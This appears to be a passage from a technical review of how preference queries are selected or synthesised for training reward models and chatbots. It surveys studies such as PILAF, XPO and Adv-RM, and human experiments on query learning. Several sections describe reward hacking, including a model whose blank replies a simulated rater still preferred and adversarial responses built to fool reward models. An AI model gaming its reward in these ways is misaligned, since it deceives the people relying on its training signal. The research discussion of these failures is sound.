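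Studies from 2024 were more positive, including *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) reports good results from Thompson sampling while the policy is training. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that its method, which combines uncertainty with variety in the prompts, substantially reduced the number of labels reward models needed. Muldrew and colleagues developed a method for DPO in the same year. In 2025, Shen and colleagues applied information-theoretic selection to reward models, and Kveton and colleagues adapted D-optimal design to DPO. Asghari and colleagues put the gains reported in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times.

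Their own experiments are larger, training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro as the simulated rater. The baseline collects every label on responses from the starting model, fits a reward model once and then trains the policy. Their full method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels, and uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to label. It also adds a small positive amount to every training signal, which stops performance from collapsing partway through training.

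Selection by uncertainty therefore accounts for only part of the tenfold saving, and the rest comes from other parts of the system. In the version without uncertainty, the policy generates 16 responses to each prompt and the rater compares two chosen at random. Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold saving at one million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond the 200,000 prompts they had for training.

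Oh and colleagues changed only the selection method. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using DPO on responses that the current policy had just generated. Their method, based on one by Muldrew and colleagues, first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs from those prompts with the widest gap in implied reward. The raters were three reward models of varying quality and several versions of GPT-5.

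Selection brought no consistent benefit. On prompts meant to test harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as the rater, all three policies tested had a higher win rate over the starting model with random pairs than with selected ones. For one policy, Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 85% with random pairs and 66% with selected ones. Selection also took 20 times as long per round, about 181 seconds instead of 9.

| Study | Pool | Rater | Baseline | Labels saved |
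|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | 16 recorded pairs at a time | Stored human labels | Random pairs | None |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 responses per prompt from one model | Reward model | Two ordinary samples | Many, when picking the best of 100 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 responses per prompt from 30 models | Language-model judge | Random pairs | At least five-sixths for DPO |
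| Asghari and colleagues | 16 responses per prompt from the current policy | Reward model | Labels all collected before training | Over 90%, for the whole system |
| Oh and colleagues | Several responses per prompt from the current policy | Reward models and GPT-5 | Random pairs | None |

The last study and ActiveUltraFeedback had contrasting results even though both used DPO and looked for wide gaps, but their pools were very different. Oh and colleagues chose among responses from a single model, which are likely to be of similar quality. Melikidze and colleagues had responses from some of the best open models and some of the weakest. Selecting for wide gaps can't help much if every response in the pool is good. When Melikidze and colleagues limited the pool to the 15 largest models, the gain from DRTS fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With the 15 smallest, it was 0.073.

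Oh and colleagues instead argue that modern models already know so much from pretraining that they need little steering, and that their ordinary responses are varied enough for random pairs to work well. Both explanations could be right. Oh and colleagues also measured the gap differently, using the policy's own implied reward, while ActiveUltraFeedback used a separate ensemble built on a strong reward model.

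Selection did seem to help in one situation, when the rater was poor and training was at risk of collapse. With the safety reward model Beaver as the rater, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on standard benchmarks when trained on random pairs, and nothing when trained on selected ones. But the standard deviation for random pairs was 15.9 points over three runs, about what you would get if one run lost 28 points and the other two lost none. A single bad run could therefore explain the difference, so this isn't much evidence that selection prevents collapse.

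Gemma-2B's collapse also shows how far a simulated rater can differ from a person. In one run with Beaver as the rater, the model's average reply shrank from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all 16 test replies were blank, yet Beaver preferred them to the starting model's replies more than 70% of the time. Any customer of the headphone shop would notice a blank reply. A higher win rate from the same simulated rater that supplied the training labels is therefore weak evidence that a selection rule works.

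### Where selection from a pool goes wrong

A common failure is to send the rater many versions of the same query. Suppose 200 of the shop's customers ask about the same error code, and the ensemble disagrees about all 200 pairs of answers. If the shop sends its 64 most uncertain pairs in one batch, they may all concern that code. The first few labels would resolve the disagreement, and the rest would be wasted. The shop could avoid this by retraining the reward model after every label, but that would be slow and keep the rater waiting.

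*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* deals with this by adding a term to its acquisition function that rewards choosing prompts that are widely spread in the language model's internal representation. ActiveUltraFeedback avoids repeated prompts more simply, by sending one pair of answers per prompt to be labelled, but this includes pairs where both answers are predictable.

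Rewarding variety also makes a method more likely to select nonsense, which can be very varied. The same 2024 paper says that its method may give high scores to meaningless prompts if they are scattered widely. It compares this to the noisy-TV problem, in which a learning agent rewarded for seeing something unexpected keeps watching a screen of static. If customers sometimes paste corrupted text into the shop's chat window, each fragment may be unlike everything else in the pool. The acquisition function would score these fragments highly, although labelling one gives no information about the others, and a simulated rater would label them all without flagging a problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes density-weighted selection, which considers how typical an item is as well as how uncertain. This filters out corrupted text, but it also lowers the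 scores of rare outputs that matter, such as instructions that would damage the headphones.

Uncertainty estimates can also fail when a model is confidently wrong. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, choosing which maths and logic problems to label with correct answers. On unlabelled problems, training treated the model's most common answer as correct, which reinforced its mistakes until training collapsed. Labelling random problems didn't prevent this, and neither did choosing problems by how the model's responses were distributed. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times looks certain, so selecting by response distribution may miss the problems that most need a label.

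The best results came from choosing the problems on which the correct answer would change the training signal most. Calculating the size of that change requires the answer, so Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict it. The classifiers learn from answers the developer has already obtained, so they have few examples to learn from at the start and improve as training continues.

Most responses in a pool never get a label. ActiveUltraFeedback labels two out of every 30 and discards the other 93%. Generating the responses for the UltraFeedback prompts took about 600 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs). The researchers also had the judge score every response so that they could compare selection rules, which took another 600 hours. A developer using one rule would need scores only for the selected pairs, which would take about 40 hours. With a language model as the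 rater, generating the pool therefore takes far more computing than labelling the selected pairs.

With human raters, a large pool is much easier to justify. At five minutes per comparison, the figure Gleave and Irving use, 60,000 labels would take 5,000 hours of people's time. If 10,000 well-chosen labels work as well, they save more than 4,000 of those hours. They also require only a sixth of the prompts, which cuts generation to about 100 GPU hours.

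A smaller pool can keep most of the benefit as long as it includes both strong and weak responses. With only the five largest and five smallest models, DRTS gained 0.090, compared with 0.112 with all 30. A developer who samples only from the current version of a chatbot can't get this contrast as easily, because bad answers become rarer as the chatbot improves. The developer then has to draw more samples to find one, add answers from weaker models, or change how the chatbot writes.

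## Steering a language model to write informative responses

ReQueST could adjust an imaginary drive by small amounts because steering angles and pixel values vary continuously. Words don't, since none lies halfway between "refund" and "repair", so developers steer a language model by changing the probabilities of the words it writes, either during sampling or through further training.

### The reweighted policy

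Suppose the headphone shop gives every possible answer y an acquisition score s(y), which estimates how useful it would be to have a rater compare that answer with the chatbot's usual reply. The shop wants to sample from a distribution q that has a high average score but stays close to the policy π. It looks for the q with the highest value of

average score under q − λ × KL(q, π)

KL divergence measures how far q has moved from π. It is the average of ln(q(y)/π(y)) over answers drawn from q, in nats, and is zero when the two distributions are identical. As in ReQueST, λ is the weight given to realism.

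The solution multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its score:

q*(y) = π(y) × e^(s(y)/λ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To check the solution, rearrange it to s(y) = λ ln(q*(y)/π(y)) + λ ln Z and substitute this for the score. The quantity to maximise becomes

λ ln Z − λ × KL(q, q*)

The first term is the same for every q. The second takes something away unless q equals q*, so q* is the best choice.

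Ordinary training from human feedback has the same form. Liu and colleagues describe its usual objective as the average reward minus a KL penalty, and *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same exponential formula for the policy that maximises this objective. Adapting this to query synthesis only requires replacing the reward with an acquisition score.

Here is the formula applied to a chatbot with only three possible answers:

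| Answer | Policy | Score | Steered, λ = 1 | Steered, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the warranty | 90% | 0.1 | 84.5% | 3.8% |
| Explains how to reinstall the firmware | 9.9% | 0.6 | 15.3% | 62.0% |
| Garbled text | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.2% | 34.2% |

The garbled text has the highest score because the reward models were trained on nothing like it and the rewards they assign it differ. When λ is 1, the shop gets somewhat more firmware answers and hardly any garbled text, and the distribution moves 0.015 nats from the policy. When λ is 0.1, the firmware answer becomes the most common, which is useful, but a third of the samples are garbled and the distribution moves 3.0 nats from the policy.

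Lowering λ to 0.05 makes 97% of the samples garbled, and the share approaches 100% as λ approaches zero. At that limit, steering is a search for the highest-scoring string, and the policy's probabilities no longer matter. Twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 can make about 10^94 strings, almost none of which are sentences. If any garbled string scores higher than every sentence, the search will favour it.

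Multiplying by the policy's probability excludes a garbled string completely only if that probability is zero. Language models normally give every string some tiny probability, so a high enough score or a low enough λ can still make any garbled string likely. Many developers cut off the least likely words at each step of sampling, which sets some probabilities to zero.

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a real chatbot. Developers instead approximate the formula one word at a time, train a copy of the policy towards it, or draw a pool of ordinary answers and pick from the pool.

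### How far selection moves the policy

Picking the highest-scoring of N sampled answers also changes the distribution of what raters see. To find out by how much, rank the policy's answers by score and let u be the share that score lower than a given answer. An answer at the median has a u of 0.5. For it to win, the other N − 1 samples must all score lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1), and any of the N samples could be the winner. Selection therefore multiplies the answer's probability by N × u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers gives a KL divergence of

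ln N − (N − 1)/N

This comes to 0.64 nats for N = 4, 2.43 for N = 30 and 3.17 for N = 64. Selection and steering can both be measured on this scale, and the distance from selection grows slowly, since each further doubling of the pool adds about 0.7 nats. The formula gives an upper limit because ties reduce the distance. With the three answers in the table, picking the best of 64 moves the distribution 2.35 nats.

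The number of nats is a poor guide to readability. Selecting one of N samples can't make any answer more than N times as likely, so if raters could read everything the policy writes, they could read everything selected from it, however large the pool. But if 1% of the policy's answers are garbled and the acquisition function ranks those highest, it selects a garbled answer 26% of the time with 30 samples and 47% of the time with 64.

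Steering can send raters more garbled text than picking the best of 64 answers, even when both diverge from the original policy by the same 3.17 nats. If 0.1% of the original policy's answers are garbled, the best of 64 will be garbled at most 6% of the time, but a steered policy could write garbled text 56% of the time. This is because KL divergence limits only the average change, so a few answers can become hundreds of times as likely. A developer worried about nonsense should therefore also cap how much more likely any single answer can become.

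The formula assumes that all N samples come from the policy, so it doesn't apply to the pool used by Melikidze and colleagues, whose 30 responses come from 30 different models. Even before any selection, one of those responses may be something the shop's own chatbot would almost never write.

### Both ends of the pool

A developer can also use the best and the worst of N samples as a pair. Selecting the worst moves as far from the policy as selecting the best, but in the opposite direction. Finding both can require many ratings, though. In one baseline that Melikidze and colleagues describe, the judge rates all 30 responses to a prompt to find a single pair.

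*West-of-N* avoids that cost by labelling new pairs without a human rater. A model trained on existing preferences compares the policy's samples in a tournament, and the winner and loser become a new pair for retraining the reward model. On three datasets, this improved reward models about as much as collecting more human feedback did, and more than two other methods of generating synthetic preferences. The researchers measured the improvement partly with an "Autorater", a separate model trained on held-out human preferences.

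A model can improve by learning from its own verdicts, probably because they are more often right on the top and bottom responses in a pool than on two ranked next to each other, and because the responses resemble what the policy writes. But if the model is confidently wrong, the tournament repeats the mistake, and only an outside rater could correct it.

### Steering one word at a time

Feng and colleagues sample from two altered copies of the policy, which also follow the reweighting formula. The score is the implied reward in the first copy and the negative of that reward in the second, with λ set to 1 in both.

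Feng and colleagues do this because of how little some labels reveal, not because of strange responses. A label on a pair with a wide quality gap gives little information because p(1 − p) is small. Their sampling compensates exactly by making each pair more common in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), which boosts a pair with an implied gap of 4 about 14 times as much as a tied pair. This is the reverse of uncertainty sampling. They prove that training on these labels moves the policy in the direction that most improves its true objective, apart from a small second-order error.

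The practical version, called PILAF, works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose that, at some point in a sentence, training has made "warranty" ten times as likely as it was in the starting model. The first altered copy of the policy multiplies the word's current probability by 10^0.1, or about 1.26, and the second multiplies it by about 0.79, before rescaling. Half of all pairs come from these two copies, and the other half come from the unaltered policy. Generating a pair takes 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

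Feng and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Skywork, an open reward model, supplied every label and scored the results. They collected labels in large rounds in one experiment and at every training step in the other. The table shows the final objective, the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence from the starting model. Higher (less negative) values are better.

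| Where the two responses came from | Labels in rounds | Labels at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| One from the policy, one from the starting model | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| Best and worst of 8 from the policy | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

PILAF performed best in both experiments. In the first, it matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% fewer labels. In the second, its final reward was almost the same as with ordinary sampling (−4.88 against −4.96), and most of its advantage came from staying closer to the starting model, with a KL divergence of 15.4 compared with 21.5 for ordinary sampling.

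The best-and-worst-of-8 baseline is a fair test of selection against steering because raters see the same number of responses under both methods. However, the baseline's responses were selected by the policy's implied reward, so a better acquisition function might have narrowed the gap.

### Training the policy to explore

PILAF changes probabilities only slightly, so it won't find a good answer that the chatbot almost never gives. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that labelling the policy's own samples can fail for the same reason. Their example has just two possible responses, and the starting model rarely gives the better one. Training with DPO on fresh samples can leave every version of the policy well short of the best one until the number of labels exceeds

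½ × e^(1/(8β))

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. That is 259 labels when β is 0.02, but about 134,000 when β is 0.01. The better response can't win a comparison before it appears in one.

The XPO method adds a term to DPO that lowers the probability of responses sampled from the starting model, which shifts probability to responses that model seldom gives. Reinforcement learning researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. For each prompt, the rater compares a response from the current policy with one from the starting model. If raters like the new responses, training on the labels keeps them likely, and if not, it makes them less likely. XPO is guaranteed to need a reasonable number of labels even when the starting model rarely gives good responses.

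The guarantee assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula on every response, however unfamiliar. Xie and colleagues argue that recognising good work is usually easier than producing it, as with checking a proof. The argument applies to the shop's audio engineer, who could test a repair method that nobody had thought of, but not to a rater who can't tell an ingenious repair from a destructive one. Exploration makes such cases more common because it moves the policy towards unprecedented responses.

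In the experiment, another language model supplied the labels over three rounds. XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, two tests of chat quality, compared with 27.3% and 24.9% for the same training without the exploration term. But Xie and colleagues warn that results on these tests can differ by three or four percentage points between runs, so chance could explain the gains. A model that other researchers had trained on the best and worst of eight responses scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7%) but lower on Arena-Hard (23.1%).

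Feng and colleagues also tested XPO's sampling combined with its training formula, which is the baseline in their table that draws one response from the starting model. This baseline came second when they collected labels in rounds and last when they collected them at every step.

Zhang and colleagues developed a similar exploration term for a method called SELM. In each of three rounds, the current model writes one response to each prompt in an existing dataset. A small ranking model, PairRM, compares the new response with the two already in the dataset and keeps the best and worst of the three. If the new response ranks second, it is discarded, and the model trains on two responses that it didn't write.

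SELM scored 24.3% on AlpacaEval 2 when starting from a version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 22.2% without the exploration term. When starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 34.7% with the term and 33.2% without it. A very small exploration weight made almost no difference, and a large one made the method less effective.

XPO and SELM make unfamiliar responses more common, then use the labels to tell which ones are good. They don't estimate how informative a particular label would be, so they are only loosely a kind of query synthesis.

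### Responses that the reward model overrates

A more direct approach is to train a model to write responses that expose the reward model's errors. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this with a method called Adv-RM. It uses two reward models, one to attack (the target) and one as a reference. A copy of the chatbot then learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

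target's reward − λ × reference's reward

This λ, usually 8 to 12, weights the reference model and is unrelated to realism. The formula applies only when the target rates the response above the starting model's average for that prompt; otherwise, the copy receives a much lower score. The copy therefore learns to write responses that the target rates highly and the reference rates very badly.

Both conditions are necessary. In a test where a larger reward model defined true quality, 93% of the generated responses fooled the target under a strict standard. When the researchers weighted the two reward models equally, this fell to 16%, since two models can give the same good response different scores. Without the threshold, it fell to zero, presumably because the copy could write responses that both models scored low.

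The formula contains no penalty for moving away from the chatbot's normal writing, and some of the results are barely readable. The Skywork reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. One of NVIDIA's Nemotron reward models accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and another favoured text without punctuation.

Yet raters can judge these queries easily. A rater who can't understand a passage of gibberish can still tell that it is worse than a clear explanation of the warranty. Four people compared 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had written what. They agreed that the target had scored the worse response higher in 100% of Adv-RM's pairs for Skywork, and in 83% and 79% for the two Nemotron models. Pairing a synthesised response with an ordinary one can therefore keep a query usable even if the synthesised response is unreadable. This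 doesn't help when both responses are fluent and the rater doesn't know enough to choose, as with the two reset sequences.

Those people took part only in the evaluation. To make training data, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with an ordinary one and assumed that the ordinary one was better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the reward model's training data, retrained the model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

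A chatbot trained with the improved reward model kept getting better for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in, but its best quality in the simulated test was only slightly higher than before. The reward model's score on RewardBench, an earlier version of the test that Melikidze and colleagues used, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the chatbot worse, possibly because the pairs were too alike. The whole procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training.

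The assumed labels are a weak point. People disagreed with the expected answer, or saw no difference, in about a fifth of the pairs aimed at the Nemotron models. If the training pairs were wrong at a similar rate, around 200 of the 1,000 would teach the reward model to reject responses that were no worse than the alternative. Having people check the labels seems feasible, since 1,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take about 83 hours. Bukharin and colleagues credit a 2016 paper with the idea of searching for responses on which reward models and people disagree, but consider using human raters in that way too expensive and difficult.

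A second reward model is also an imperfect substitute for a person. If both models overrate the same response, Adv-RM's training does not favour generating it. Both models are most likely to miss the errors that matter most, such as a fluent but false statement that most reward models would rate highly.

### Changing one thing at a time

Steering can also start from an ordinary response and change one attribute. The shop could take an answer about refunds, make only its tone warmer, and ask a rater which version is better. Everything else stays the same, so the label is only about tone.

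This resembles the local queries that Awasthi and colleagues studied, and the two versions may again be too similar to rank. An edit can also change more than the developer intended. For example, replacing "reset" with "restart" as a synonym could change what the customer does to the headphones.

The closest experimental evidence comes from two baseline attacks on reward models in a study by Bukharin and colleagues. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other had a language model rewrite responses in one of five styles, including Shakespearean English and biblical prose. In the simulated test, the style changes never led the target reward model to prefer a worse response. The synonyms did so for 19% of the held-out prompts, but never under the strict standard. Bukharin and colleagues explain that such small changes in meaning rarely make the two reward models disagree.

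An edit that doesn't mislead a reward model could still be a useful query, because its label can confirm or refine the model's estimate. The experiments didn't test this, since nobody trained a reward model on labels for the edited pairs.

The edited pairs reveal a problem with simulated raters. When the researchers used synonyms to attack Skywork, people judged the attack successful 20% of the time. For the two language models that served as judges, the rate was 56% with DeepSeek-R1 and 2% with Llama 405B. The two simulated raters would have supplied very different labels for the same small changes, and neither rate was close to the human one.

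### The chatbot's own responses or other models'

Researchers call a label on-policy if the current policy wrote the responses, and off-policy if another model or an earlier version of the policy wrote them. Steering makes labels less on-policy, so its value depends on how much it matters that labels are on-policy.

The case for on-policy labels is that an error in the reward model does harm only when the policy writes the response it misjudges. Suppose the shop's chatbot has many equally good answers, and the reward model scores them all correctly except one, which it overrates by 1 point. If the chatbot gives that answer once in 10,000 times, the error raises the average reward by only 0.0001. Labelling a common answer seems a better use of a rater's time.

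Training can turn that same error into a serious problem. It aims for a policy that multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β). With β at 0.1, the value that Feng and colleagues used, the one-point error makes the overrated answer about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others, so that it makes up 69% of the chatbot's answers. If the reward model had overrated it by only 0.1 points, it would still make up less than 0.03%. Labels on responses far from the current policy are therefore most useful where the reward model may be overrating a response by a wide margin, and Adv-RM searches for such responses.

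Policies move a long way in training. In Feng and colleagues' first experiment, the trained models' KL divergence from the starting model was between 23 and 35 nats. Reaching 25 nats by picking the best of N samples would take at least 200 billion samples, so raters who label any realistic pool from the starting model could not see what the trained model will typically write.

On-policy labelling can still catch the error if it continues throughout training. Once the overrated answer has become about 150 times as likely relative to the others, it makes up 1.5% of the chatbot's output, so a rater would probably see it before it came to dominate. Off-policy queries are more useful when a developer collects all the labels first, trains in large jumps, or can't risk the chatbot giving the bad answer even briefly. Bukharin and colleagues tested their method with reward models that stayed fixed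 while the chatbot trained, which is where it should help most.

The experiments don't settle whether raters should label only on-policy responses, meaning those from the model as it is being trained. Xie and colleagues cite four studies from 2023 and 2024 which suggest that DPO on a fixed dataset does worse than reinforcement learning because it lacks on-policy responses. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, replacing one of the two on-policy responses with one from the starting model helped when labels came in rounds and hurt when they came at every step. The baseline with two on-policy responses also used a different training formula, so the source of the responses may not explain either result. In experiments with simulated agents, Hu and colleagues found that labels on recent behaviour were more useful for training than labels on older behaviour.

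However, Melikidze and colleagues got large gains from DPO on responses that all came from other models. Some of those responses were much better than the trained model could have written. A developer already working with the strongest available model wouldn't have that advantage.

Bukharin and colleagues tested more directly whether odd responses are worth labelling. They compared Adv-RM with RRM, which pairs a response with one written for a different prompt and assumes that the second is worse. RRM kept training fairly stable, but Adv-RM did much better, so targeting the reward model's errors worked better than adding unsuitable responses at random.

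They also trained a policy against an ordinary reward model for three times the training length that gave the best results. The policy often still wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, and it fooled the reward model on only about 8% of prompts in the simulated test. Adv-RM's gibberish therefore doesn't show what ordinary training would soon produce. Labels on the gibberish still improved training, perhaps because they corrected weaknesses in the reward model that less extreme responses also exploit.

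### Who read the responses

Most of these results come from experiments in which nobody read the steered responses:

| Study | Source of the labels | People who read the generated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Reward model | None reported |
| Xie and colleagues | Preference model | None reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Small ranking model | None reported |
| *West-of-N* | The tournament's own verdicts | None for the labels |
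| Bukharin and colleagues | Assumed | Four, in the evaluation only |

The one study with human readers suggests that a simulated rater can miss obvious faults. For the Nemotron model that accepted gibberish, people judged 83% of the attacks successful, compared with 71% when DeepSeek-R1 was the judge and 24% when Llama 405B was. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which counted a language model's verdict only if it stayed the same when the two responses were swapped. Bukharin and colleagues add that adversarial responses may fool the judges as well as the reward model.

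The four human readers could only mark one response as better or the two as similar. They couldn't report that they didn't understand a pair, so the study can't show how often steering produced a query that a person couldn't judge.

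## Experiments in which people answered the queries

In 1990, Baum and Lang tested query learning with a program answering every query, and it worked well. Two years later they replaced the program with people and reported the result in *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle is Used*. Researchers have cited that experiment against synthesised queries ever since, although their accounts differ on what the people did.

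### The edge of a digit

The task was to tell two handwritten digits apart, say a 4 and a 7. The method starts with one image of each and searches the straight line between them for the point where one digit turns into the other. Each point on that line is an image whose pixel values are a weighted average of the two originals. A pixel that is black in the 4 and white in the 7 is mid-grey at the halfway point, so the halfway image shows both digits at half strength, one on top of the other, which nobody would write by hand. A person trying to draw something between a 4 and a 7 would bend the strokes, producing a shape that doesn't lie on the line.

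Angluin and colleagues describe people responding very inconsistently to a blurred image midway between a 5 and a 7. They add that psychologists find this normal, since people are seldom consistent about exactly where a concept ends. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) describes a similar case, in which a user can't label a fusion of a 3 and a 5.

*Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) quotes the original paper as describing a different procedure. Lang and Baum expected many errors if people had to type a label for each image flashed on a screen, so they let people scan through the images with a mouse and click on one that seemed to lie "right at the edge of recognizability". One click replaced a whole binary search. If the answers were inconsistent, presumably people clicked in different places, rather than typing "5" at one time and "7" at another.

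Lang and Baum compared the result with five alternatives. Three were ordinary learning algorithms that received additional labelled digits from the dataset instead of the clicks, and all three did better. A rule that used no further information also did better. It gave each new image the label of the closer starting image, which puts the boundary halfway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line joining them. Only a randomly tilted boundary through the midpoint did worse than the one based on people's clicks. The clicks therefore seem to have carried some information, but the program would have done better using only the two starting images.

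Part of the trouble may be that the method magnifies small errors in the answers. The 1990 version works out the boundary's direction from points that lie close together. With two inputs, the boundary is a line through two points. If the points are 1 unit apart and each is off by 0.2 in opposite directions, the line tilts by 22 degrees. If they are 4 units apart, the same errors tilt it by only 6. The points can be very close together if a program answers to ten binary digits, but not if a person is clicking on a blur. This explanation is a guess, because the 1992 version differed somewhat from the 1990 one. Lang and Baum themselves concluded that people cannot find the boundary.

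Bary gives two reasons not to judge synthesised queries by this experiment. Finding the boundary between two digits is an unnatural task, and it is easy to think of questions that would suit people better. The algorithm also did not use the extra random examples that the theory allows it to draw alongside its queries.

The experiment also can't show which of two faults in the images caused the poor result. The images were unlike anything people write, and they were as close as possible to the point where either label would fit, because the search looks for such images. A person shown a 5 superimposed on a 7 may see both digits clearly and still have no good way to choose between them. Replacing the blurs with convincing handwriting would have fixed the first fault but not the second.

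### Sentences edited one word at a time

An easy way to keep a synthesised text query readable is to start from a sentence that somebody wrote. *Textual Membership Queries* (Zarecki and Markovitch, 2018) did this for classifying sentences, for example as positive or negative opinions of films. Zarecki and Markovitch point out that in the theory of local queries, the learner changes an item's features, and a person can't always read the result. If a program represents a sentence by the words it contains, "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" have the same representation, and a list such as "man, dog, cat" corresponds to no particular sentence. Their program therefore edits the sentence itself.

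The program picks a verb, noun or adjective and swaps it for one of the ten nearest words in a representation that groups words by both meaning and grammatical role. A parser rejects any swap that changes the sentence's structure. The program then searches the possible edits for sentences whose labels the current classifier predicts with the least confidence. One search changed "I thought Star Wars was really boring" to "I thought Star Wars was really fascinating". The edits are meant to keep the grammar but not the meaning, since the most useful ones reverse the label with very little change in wording.

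In the learning experiments, Zarecki and Markovitch used a classifier trained on the whole of each dataset to supply the labels instead of people. They explain that every run synthesises different sentences, so each run would need fresh labels, and they repeated the main test 20 times on five datasets. The need for fresh labels probably explains much of the shortage of human evidence on query synthesis. Gleave and Irving could test pool-based selection with stored human labels because the comparisons already existed, but people can't label a synthesised sentence until a program has written it.

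To check the simulated rater, people labelled 100 synthesised sentences for each dataset. The rater's accuracy on real sentences ranged from 86% to 95%, and its accuracy on the synthesised ones differed by at most 2%. This is one of the few direct tests of a simulated rater on synthesised queries, but it is small. With 100 sentences and an accuracy of about 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the test could have missed a real drop of several points.

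In the other check, university students judged whether sentences were fully comprehensible. They saw 500 original sentences, 500 edited ones and 500 that a language model had completed from the middle onwards. Every sentence appeared twice.

| Source of the sentence | Comprehensible |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | 96% |
| Edited by the program | 95% |
| Completed by a language model | 21% |

The language model was a small recurrent network of a type developers abandoned long ago, so the 21% isn't relevant to a current chatbot. The 95% is more informative because it shows that a search for uncertain sentences can avoid gibberish if each step stays close to real text. Readability can still decline over several steps. In one failure, the program began with "Da Vinci Code sucked, as expected", then changed the last word to "forecasted" and then to "preprogrammed".

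Even that sentence is easy to label, because anyone can tell that the writer disliked the film. The students reported only on comprehensibility, which is separate from ease of labelling. An edited repair instruction could score 100% for comprehensibility even if its readers had no idea whether it would fix the headphones.

Bary got similar information from people without synthesising anything, by having them point out the words that mattered instead of changing one word at a time to see whether the label changed. Crowd workers had marked each of 13,140 tweets as positive, negative or neutral and had highlighted the words and phrases that expressed a feeling. Bary trained one classifier on all 3,182 reasonably common words and another on only the 1,391 that somebody had highlighted.

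The classifier that used only the highlighted words did better at every training size than the one that used all the words. With a tenth of the training tweets, its precision on positive tweets was 0.77, meaning that 77% of the tweets it called positive were positive. The classifier with all the words reached only 0.71 with the full training set, partly because it had learned to rely on names such as "nick" and "justin". Letting a program pick the same number of words helped much less, so people's choice of words mattered, not just the shorter list.

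The headphone shop could apply this to its 20-sentence answer by having a rater read it once and highlight the sentences that made it acceptable, instead of judging 20 versions that each leave out a different sentence. This assumes that people know what swayed them, which is fair for an angry tweet but perhaps less so for a long technical answer. The tweets also show that people can't always make the distinctions a developer has in mind. The crowd workers originally had separate labels for "objective" and "neutral", but they mixed them up so often that the organisers merged the two.

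### Easy and hard questions about robots

The theory of comparisons predicts that volume removal will produce pairs too close for people to choose between and that information gain will avoid them. Bıyık and colleagues tested this prediction on people in 2019. Fifteen participants took part in two simulated tasks, in which a car drove near another vehicle and a robot tossed an object into baskets. Twelve took part in a third task, in which a Fetch robot, which has an arm on a mobile base, had to reach for something among obstacles.

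Participants first ranked the features of the task, described in plain language, so that their preferences would be more consistent. They then answered 30 questions, each a choice between two movements. Fifteen of the questions were chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain. They appeared in random order, and participants didn't know which method had chosen each question. After each question, participants rated how easy it had been to choose, from 1 to 7, and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

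In all three tasks, participants found the information-gain questions easier (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced several pairs they couldn't tell apart, a problem that information gain avoided. That difference was statistically significant in both simulated tasks but not with the Fetch robot. In the simulated tasks, participants also watched the best movement according to each of the two learned reward functions. They preferred the movement based on the reward function learned from the information-gain questions (p < 0.05).

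Some of these p-values may be too low. The test for the ease ratings assumes that the ratings are independent, but 15 ratings from one person are not. If the test counted each rating separately, the evidence is weaker than it looks. The consistent result across three tasks is more reassuring than any single p-value.

Both methods selected from 500,000 randomly sampled pairs, so every movement was physically possible. Volume removal evidently still selected pairs that looked identical to a person. Using a pool of realistic movements does not stop an acquisition function from selecting pairs with no visible difference.

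The results on wrong answers and learning speed come from simulated users. Bıyık and colleagues created 100 of them per experiment, each with randomly chosen preferences, so they could count an answer as wrong when it contradicted those preferences. Information gain produced far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, particularly among the early questions, and it learned faster in every environment. It produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than randomly chosen pairs did. Adding an "About Equal" button reduced wrong answers under both information gain and volume removal.

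Nobody can count real people's wrong answers in the same way, because nobody knows their true reward function. The final choice between two movements is therefore the only evidence from people about learning, and it reflects 15 answers per method. Participants also had no "About Equal" button, so they had to pick an option even when they saw no difference, and the program treated that pick as a preference. These forced guesses may partly explain volume removal's poor result at the end.

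The user study also had no randomly chosen questions, so it can't show whether choosing questions by information gain works better with people than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips on which three reward models disagreed, but they used labels from a program instead of people when they compared this rule with random choice.

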